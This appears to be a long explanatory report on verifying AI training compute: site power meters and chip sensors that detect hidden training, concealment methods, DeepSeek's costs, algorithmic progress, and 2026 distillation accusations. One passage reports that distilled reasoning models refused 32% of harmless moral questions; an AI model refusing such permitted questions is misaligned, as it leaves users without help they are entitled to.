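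In the simulated training run, the step repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and power falls by about 30% during each pause. The drop in *EasyRider* is 80%, so the test doesn't depend on unusually strong swings. The researchers also made inference noisier than it would probably be at a real site by treating it as one serving system rather than many independent ones.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every step for anything from seconds to hours. A test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency may therefore miss the run. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a signal as its frequency changes.

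The program takes five minutes of meter readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping segments of 16 seconds. In each segment, it measures how strongly power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then chooses one frequency per segment to get the highest possible score:

V = (sum of contrasts − sum of jumps) / 36

A contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the fluctuation's strength at the chosen frequency to its strength at the median frequency in that segment. A jump is the number of frequency steps between the frequencies chosen in consecutive segments. There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but a standard method finds the best one without trying them all. A training rhythm scores well because it stays strong and its frequency changes slowly. The strongest frequencies in random noise jump around, so a path that follows them incurs a larger penalty. In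 one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

The researchers set that threshold so that 1% of five-minute recordings without a large training run would cause a false alarm. When nobody tried to hide the training, the tracker detected every run at low and moderate drift and 96% at the largest drift they tested. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% with slight drift and 23% with moderate drift.

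A simple meter is enough if it takes two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second was just as bad, because the average covers roughly one whole cycle and the rise and fall cancel out. Ordinary billing meters, which record use over minutes or hours, would therefore not detect the rhythm.

### A day of measurements

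A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive recordings. For each one, they calculated p, the share of recordings without a large training run that score at least as high, and converted it to

evidence = 1 / (2√p)

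They multiplied these values together and raised an alarm once the product passed 1,000. A recording with p = 1% multiplies the product by 5, while one with p = 100% halves it. Five recordings in a row at 1% would trigger an alarm, since 5⁵ = 3,125. If recordings from an honest site are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%, however long inspectors watch. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms.

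The researchers also tested eight ways of concealing a training run, at a total of 46 settings. The tracker still detected training in at least 95% of five-minute recordings at 43 of those settings. The strongest concealment they found, a variant they tested separately, hid training in 73% of recordings. Against that variant, the combined test detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Longer monitoring would not help much with the remaining 13%, because the evidence did not grow on average for nearly all of those runs.

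Concealment also made training less efficient. In tests with a small language model of 30 million parameters, the strongest variant needed 93% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same result. Adjusting the training settings reduced this to 81%. Another variant, which the combined test caught every time within six hours, needed 267% more.

If the 93% increase in training time held for a 10²⁵ FLOP run, 10,000 H100s would need about 56 days instead of 29. A company in a close race might reject that delay. A government might accept it, since the Soviet Union was willing to build reactors inside a mountain. Nobody knows whether the slowdown would be similar for a frontier model, which is thousands of times larger than the one in the test.

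### Sensors closer to the chips

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured a real chip from much closer. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, they clamped a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen before. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the model's weights, which causes a brief, deep dip in power.

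In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce about themselves. In tests on nine chip models, they identified training with 98.2% accuracy. The readings came only once a second, too slowly to capture the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues track, but they covered memory use, temperature and data traffic as well as power.

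| Sensor | Readings a second | Tested on | Without special concealment | Hardest concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter on the site's supply | 2 or more | Simulated data center | At least 96% of runs detected | 87% of runs caught in a day |
| Probe on a chip's supply cables | 10 million | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| The chip's own readings | 1 | Nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy, some disguised work included | 43% to 87% |

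The percentages in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the sensors. The extra time or computation that concealment requires is easier to compare. Gargiulo and Kulp's concealment methods reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so the same work would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. For the site meter, the two most effective methods required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computation.

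Like missile telemetry, a chip's own readings are made for the owner's engineers, and the owner can tamper with them. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the hardware prevents forgery, and their paper lists secure components that engineers would still have to add. An inspector could avoid this problem by using a separate probe, but would need physical access to the chips and probably continuous monitoring on site.

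Inspectors might also be able to detect forbidden work without having examples of it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, first recorded an H200 doing its declared work and then looked for anything different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The monitor's accuracy depends on that first recording. If the recording leaves out some of the permitted work, the monitor may sound the alarm almost constantly when the chip does that work, which at least reveals the mistake. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss training without any sign of trouble. Kimpson also didn't test the monitor against an operator who adapts to it.

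Even a reliable detector would not show how much computation a site had done. The same amount of electricity can support very different amounts of computing, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that, in the worst case, total power use could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because some number formats let a chip do more operations a second. Giving inspectors more information, including the ability to rerun the declared work, reduced it to 5.9%.

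CIA analysts had a similar difficulty with Soviet enrichment because they knew a plant's electricity supply better than its efficiency. Changes in a site's power draw over time can show what kind of work it is doing, but inspectors would need records, or copies of the work to rerun, to establish how large that work is.

### Rhythms without training, and training without a rhythm

The site-meter results come entirely from simulated data. The simulated training follows a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). Ko and Zhu took their figures from published measurements but could not check the model against a real site. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference simulation themselves and had no measured traces to compare it with. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, false alarms will be more common.

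Some work that trains no model also draws power in a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including inference requests that arrive at fixed intervals and a power controller that cycles by itself. They tested three methods that use several features of the power signal, and each classified all five loads as training at least 97% of the time. Running a finished model on a large batch of test questions could also be mistaken for training. An alarm would therefore justify asking for a site's records but would not prove a violation.

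The tracker looks for power swings that repeat about every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but the swings in other training runs can be slower. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. Inspectors could extend the search to slower swings, but they would have to analyze longer segments.

The rhythm also weakens when chips stop working in step. In the simulations, the methods detected between 47% and 100% of loosely synchronized runs, depending on the method used. Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in distributed training could undermine methods that rely on close links between chips. A developer who splits a run among several sites may still synchronize the chips within each site, which would produce several smaller rhythms instead of a single large one.

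Operators may remove the rhythm without meaning to hide anything, because large power swings can damage equipment and destabilize the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Engineers there eliminated the training pulses from its power draw and slowed training by less than 3%. That is a far smaller penalty than concealment carried in the simulations, so the claim that hiding training carries a large penalty holds only for the methods Kimpson and colleagues evaluated.

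Grid companies increasingly require large sites to smooth their power draw to some extent. Southern Company, an American utility, limits a large site's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. The limit still permits a rhythm of several megawatts, which might be detectable. But a site with no visible rhythm may still be training a model. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter closer to the chips, between them and any smoothing equipment, which would help at only some sites.

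Some training takes place outside one large run. Z.ai, for example, obtained all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 from training after the initial large run. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer trains it on the results. Generating the attempts is inference, so the combined workload may have a weaker or less regular rhythm than the training in the simulation. An agreement might also permit fine-tuning or small training runs, and inspectors could not tell from a rhythm in the power draw whether a run was within the permitted size.

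### A tool for inspectors

Kimpson and colleagues assume that inspectors own the meter, choose its specification and would notice tampering. The host therefore has to let them install it, so the method is useful to a country's own regulator or to foreign inspectors under an agreement. Baker and colleagues treat such sensors as a layer of verification separate from national intelligence. They expect that the sensors can be circumvented until researchers solve several technical problems.

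A host might accept a slow meter at the site's power input more readily than probes on its chips. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the weights of AI models. A probe that takes millions of readings a second could therefore be used for spying. A meter that reads the whole site's power twice a second would expose much less. The problem Vaynman and Volpe describe, that a closer look reveals too many other secrets, is smaller with such a meter than with an inspector walking through the building.

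A spy agency would have trouble getting the same data. The photographs and publications that the CIA used to estimate a Soviet plant's power supply could not have shown how power changed within a second. An agency might get better data by penetrating the local utility. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026) finds that existing grid sensors are highly effective at monitoring slow oscillations, and Dominion's record shows that they can detect a data center's power oscillations from outside the site. A stolen record could support other evidence that a site was training a model. But the agency could not choose where the sensor was placed, exclude other customers on the same line from the readings, or be sure that the host had not altered the data.

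## Software progress: DeepSeek and the limits of compute estimates

Chip counts, satellite images and power readings can at best show how much computation a developer has done. The capability of the resulting model also depends on software, which leaves no physical trace. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised many people in the West by releasing a model close to the best American ones despite having limited access to advanced chips.

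DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. On 20 January it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by about $600 billion in one day, a record loss, as TechSpot reported. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could build such a model cheaply, other developers would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips.

### What DeepSeek had already published

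Most of the relevant facts were public before R1 came out. DeepSeek described the design of an earlier model, V2, in May 2024 and put a preview of R1 online in November. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) appeared in late December, more than three weeks before R1's release. It gives V3's size, the amount of training data, the number of chips and the cost, and reports that DeepSeek used a model from the "DeepSeek R1 series" to improve V3's reasoning.

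According to the report, DeepSeek saved computation by dividing most of V3's 671 billion parameters among many "experts" and using only a few experts for each token. As a result, only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which is faster than the more common 16-bit. Its H800 chips, which Nvidia had made for China, exchanged data more slowly than H100s, but DeepSeek's engineers made up for much of that handicap by scheduling the work so that the chips kept calculating while they exchanged data.

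*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem for the company, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were.

These reports were in English, and both they and V3's weights were free to download. People were therefore surprised largely because they hadn't read or believed the open evidence. But the published material didn't show how many chips DeepSeek owned or how much it had spent on earlier experiments. Learning that would have required the kind of tracking analysts use for chip shipments and data centers.

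### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek calculated V3's cost by multiplying the hours its chips worked by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

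The initial training took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek ran V3 on its own cluster, so the $5.6 million is not what it paid. The report states that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The $5.6 million covers V3 alone, although much of the news coverage treated it as the price of R1.

DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost in September 2025, in material accompanying a paper in *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, turning the base model into R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. A Reuters story carried by CTV News reported that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 H800s. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $82,000, so the $294,000 must include other work, mainly an experimental predecessor called R1-Zero.

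### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with orders for many more H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. It put spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. TechSpot gave SemiAnalysis's total as around 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation, which includes all three types. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading.

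The $1.6 billion and $5.6 million figures could both be right, although some reports presented the first as a refutation of the second. Fifty thousand chips provide 438 million chip-hours a year, and V3's training used 0.6% of that. With only 20,000 chips, the share would be 1.6%. A company can train one model cheaply and still need many chips for the experiments that make it possible and for serving customers.

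How DeepSeek acquired its chips is still disputed. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the United States banned their export to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In the *Nature* material, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, an older chip, and said it had used them to prepare experiments with a smaller model. Chinese companies could legally buy A100s until October 2022, so owning them isn't evidence of smuggling, and the disclosure didn't settle the dispute over the H100s.

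### Six operations per parameter per token

Outsiders can check a developer's account of a training run with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 6ND in total.

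For V3, the relevant number of parameters is the 37 billion active ones:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high.

This result fits the chip-hours DeepSeek reported. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, which is about a third of an H800's peak rate at 16-bit precision and a sixth of its peak at 8-bit. Both fractions are plausible. If DeepSeek had claimed only 500,000 chip-hours, each chip would have had to run at more than 90% of its 8-bit peak, and analysts would have had good reason to doubt the claim.

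*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) makes a similar check. Its formulas predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Such checks show only that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another. If DeepSeek had understated both the tokens and the hours by the same proportion, the numbers would still agree, and nobody could detect the error from V3's weights.

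Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3. The formula gives a similar ratio. Llama used all of its 405 billion parameters for each of about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* judges that V3 performed at least as well as Llama. An observer who assumed in late 2024 that a model of this quality needed as much computation as Meta used would have overestimated the computation in V3's training run more than tenfold.

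### Anthropic's disclosure

The formula is much less useful when a developer publishes neither number. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, from which anyone could calculate about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size and training compute. For such closed models, outsiders have to estimate training compute from prices, response speeds and the chips a company is thought to have.

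On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public compute estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figure includes post-training.

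One outside estimator has shown which assumptions might have been wrong. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Nesov revised these to about 450 billion and 60. If r is the number of tokens per active parameter, then D = rN and the formula becomes

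training FLOP ≈ 6 × r × N²

The old assumptions give 3.0 × 10²⁶ and the new ones give 7.3 × 10²⁵. Halving r halves the estimate, and reducing N by about a third halves it again, because N is squared. Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's prices and how efficiently its chips probably run, so a modest error in either could change the estimate substantially.

Anthropic wrote "most," so its statement allows for some frontier models that need more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶. Kaplan also wrote that computation is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

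But the disclosure weakens rules based on a single compute threshold. California's frontier AI safety law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, includes McCandlish's warning that such a threshold can miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June, although it expects this to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'.

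Software progress also changes what a foreign observer should look for. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 30,000 H100s about 96 days at 40% of their peak rate and draw about 30 megawatts. Satellites could find a site of that size, but it would be a fifth the size of the Meta data center that smoothed out its training pulses. The LessWrong user backslashN concluded that the news was bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities need. If Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and new methods have since made training three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it.

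### Sixfold a year

Algorithmic efficiency can improve through better data as well as better algorithms, according to Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They first placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F:

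C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

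e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

After two years, a result that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1/36 as much, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3. A thousand H100s drawing 1 megawatt could do that much computation in about 80 days, and a site of that size needs no more cooling than a hotel or a supermarket. This 36-fold reduction in compute is about as large as the reduction in electricity per unit of enrichment when the Soviet Union replaced gaseous diffusion with centrifuges.

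The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because of k. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, while using Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. The full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain, and other methods give different rates.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | FLOP needed after two years for a 10²⁶ result |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× (1 to 50×) | 3 × 10²⁴ (4 × 10²² to 10²⁶) |
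| Ho and colleagues, models with the best algorithms | 9× (3 to 40×) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ (6 × 10²² to 1.1 × 10²⁵) |
| 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6× | 3 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | About 2.3× | 2 × 10²⁵ |

The last row converts a ten-year total into a yearly average. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes a total gain of about 3,360-fold to the improvements it examined, compared with 22,000-fold in an earlier estimate. It traces 72% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If progress comes in such large jumps, a yearly average is a poor guide to any particular two years.

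The same study finds that gains depend on the size of the training run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have improved efficiency by only a factor of 20. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which splitting a model into experts improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but fourfold at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues assumed that gains are the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. If the assumption is wrong, a secret developer with few chips would benefit less from new algorithms than a large company would.

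DeepSeek's lead over Meta was also larger than the general trend predicts. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, five months of progress reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 2, but V3 used 11 times less than Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the difference must have come from choices the two companies made, such as Meta's decision to keep all of its model's parameters active. An observer can't use an average rate of progress to identify which company has found a better method.

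Progress may have sped up since these estimates. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that measures of capability showed no comparable acceleration.

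Loss can also stay the same while capability improves. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137, because of the reinforcement learning after its initial training. An observer who knew exactly how the initial training had gone could therefore still misjudge the finished model.

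### Flyorov and the missing papers

Physical measurements may reveal little about software, but what researchers publish, or stop publishing, might reveal more. According to the Linda Hall Library, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist and Red Army lieutenant, searched Western journals in 1942 for papers on nuclear fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that these countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet program. The Nuclear Museum records that Flyorov also wrote to Kurchatov, the Soviet project's future scientific director.

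The silence was striking because physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission in the year after its discovery. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes how the papers stopped. In 1939, leading American and British physicists agreed to withhold their results, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused, and publication continued for about another year. In April 1940, the American physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published. The physicists who pressed for secrecy had mainly worried about Germany, but the gap in the journals alerted a Soviet reader.

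Flyorov was right about Britain and the United States but only partly right about Germany, where scientists worked on fission in secret but never mounted a full-scale bomb program. The missing papers suggested secrecy but did not show how large or successful the hidden work was. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* notes that Soviet intelligence confirmed the Western nuclear work before the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943. Soviet agents in Britain had begun reporting on bomb research in 1941, so the letter was not the Soviet government's only evidence.

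### Silence from an AI company

AI companies withhold results for commercial reasons, whether or not they have a secret government project. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledging that publishing loss figures would show competitors where the company stood. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that the world currently can't see what is happening inside AI labs.

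Silence is weaker evidence of a secret project the more often it would occur without one. Suppose that an observer in 1942 gave a secret bomb project a 20% chance before looking at the journals. If the papers would stop in 90% of cases with such a project and 10% of cases without one, their disappearance would raise the chance to 69%. Now suppose that an observer gives a secret military AI project the same 20% chance, but that the company would stay silent in 95% of cases with such a project and 85% of cases without one. Its silence would raise the chance only to 22%. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the cases would remain under any reasonable figures.

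A sudden change in what a company publishes is more informative than a constant habit, although it can also have an ordinary cause. OpenAI stopped publishing its models' sizes with GPT-4, citing competition and safety. If several companies that normally publish, such as DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors, all stopped publishing on the same topic within a few months, that would be a stronger warning. Commercial rivals have little reason to act together, so a government order would be a more likely explanation. Even then, the order might aim only to protect the companies' commercial lead.

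Outsiders can also learn from the omissions a company agrees to disclose. METR had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted its report and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore knew roughly what kinds of evidence were missing, whereas Flyorov had to notice the gap himself.

### Staff, job postings and travel

Researchers' names can disappear from publications, just as topics can. The V3 report ends with a list of contributors, and outsiders can compare such lists over time to see who works on what. If a well-known researcher stops appearing on papers but hasn't left the company, that person may have moved to secret work. CIA analysts found a similar clue in towns that had vanished from a Soviet list. But researchers also stop publishing when they become managers or work on products.

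Hiring is harder to conceal because a growing company has to attract outsiders. The podcast page *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026) lists a discussion of what Chinese job postings reveal about AI companies. A posting might name the chips an engineer will work with, or show that a company is starting to build its own data centers. But postings show only what a company intends to do, and a secret project could recruit through personal contacts instead.

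Travel limits show whom a government considers valuable. In February 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that travelers might reveal confidential information or that the United States might detain executives as leverage in negotiations. Either fear would be reasonable even if the travelers did ordinary commercial work. The advice also became public more than a month after R1's release, so it could not have given outside observers advance warning about DeepSeek.

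## Distillation: copying a model through its public interface

Distillation is training a model on another model's answers. A rival can do this to a company that publishes nothing about its methods if the company sells its models' answers. In 2026, American AI companies and the US government accused Chinese developers of distillation on a huge scale. The accusations relied largely on the American companies' own customer records.

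### From prompts to a trained model

The rival first writes a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks, and sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, through the same interface that paying customers use. It saves the answers and discards the bad ones, for example by running the code to see if it works. It then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest one token at a time. For each answer, training tries to reduce

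loss = −Σ ln p

where p is the probability the student gives to each token the teacher wrote, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. A token to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, and one to which it gave 90% adds only 0.1.

AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the scores, in percent, of DeepSeek's R1 and much smaller models trained on its answers.

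| Model | Parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The answers most useful for training a student model include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, so American companies usually show customers only a summary of it. But *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that students could still gain some ability from commercial models' summaries.

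### Skills transfer better than facts

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) uses an artificial task to separate knowledge from skill. Each "fact" was a table of random digits, which a model could only memorize. The skill was combining results from several tables. The student models already knew 20 tables and could solve chains, in which each step uses the result just before it, but not trees, in which the model has to hold on to an earlier result and combine it with a later one. One teacher model could solve trees, and another knew five extra tables.

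Students distilled from the first teacher solved 79% of trees whose structure appeared in neither the teacher's training nor their own, while students of a teacher with no extra skill solved less than 1%. The second teacher's facts hardly transferred to its students, who answered 13% of single questions about the extra tables and less than 1% of chains that used them.

This gap depends partly on the training method. In the main experiment, the students wrote their own answers, and the training compared their probabilities for each possible next token with the teacher's. It weighted each token by the student's probability, so a correct digit had little effect if the student gave it almost no probability. When Tang and Yang weighted by the teacher's probability instead, students learned far more of the facts. Training on a teacher's written answers resembles this second method, so a rival with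 access only to the public interface can copy facts, but it has to collect answers that contain them.

Knowledge still seems harder to copy. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports that standard versions of both methods improved reasoning but weakened factual recall when researchers used them midway through training.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports more mixed results for distilled reasoning models. They leaked private information less often than ordinary models in one test (50% against 97%), but refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for ordinary models.

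### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House of Representatives' committee on China. OpenAI said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defenses, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* adds that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had hidden their origin behind third-party services, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically.

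Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used services that resell it. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cited a Google report on distillation alongside those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

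In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, the total was much higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them.

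| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
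| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |

The seventh company, SenseTime, had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. The counts don't measure training data directly, since some exchanges served other purposes. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. They also saved at least some of those answers for training.

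The US government's accusations also grew stronger. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China and other foreign actors of large-scale distillation, according to ASIS International. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on the Chinese campaigns. They called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

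China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Its reply doesn't address the false accounts central to Anthropic's complaint. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* when the paper published its story on the June letter.

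### What outsiders could check

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with "high confidence". It used internet addresses, technical details attached to each request and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Details of other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans.

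Outsiders could check the product plans and the staff profiles but not the records that linked them to the accounts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a study by a Washington research group, therefore treats the counts as companies' allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports limits on their chip purchases, so it benefits if people believe the accusations. OpenAI has described similar activity, which makes the accusations more credible, but its interests are much like Anthropic's.

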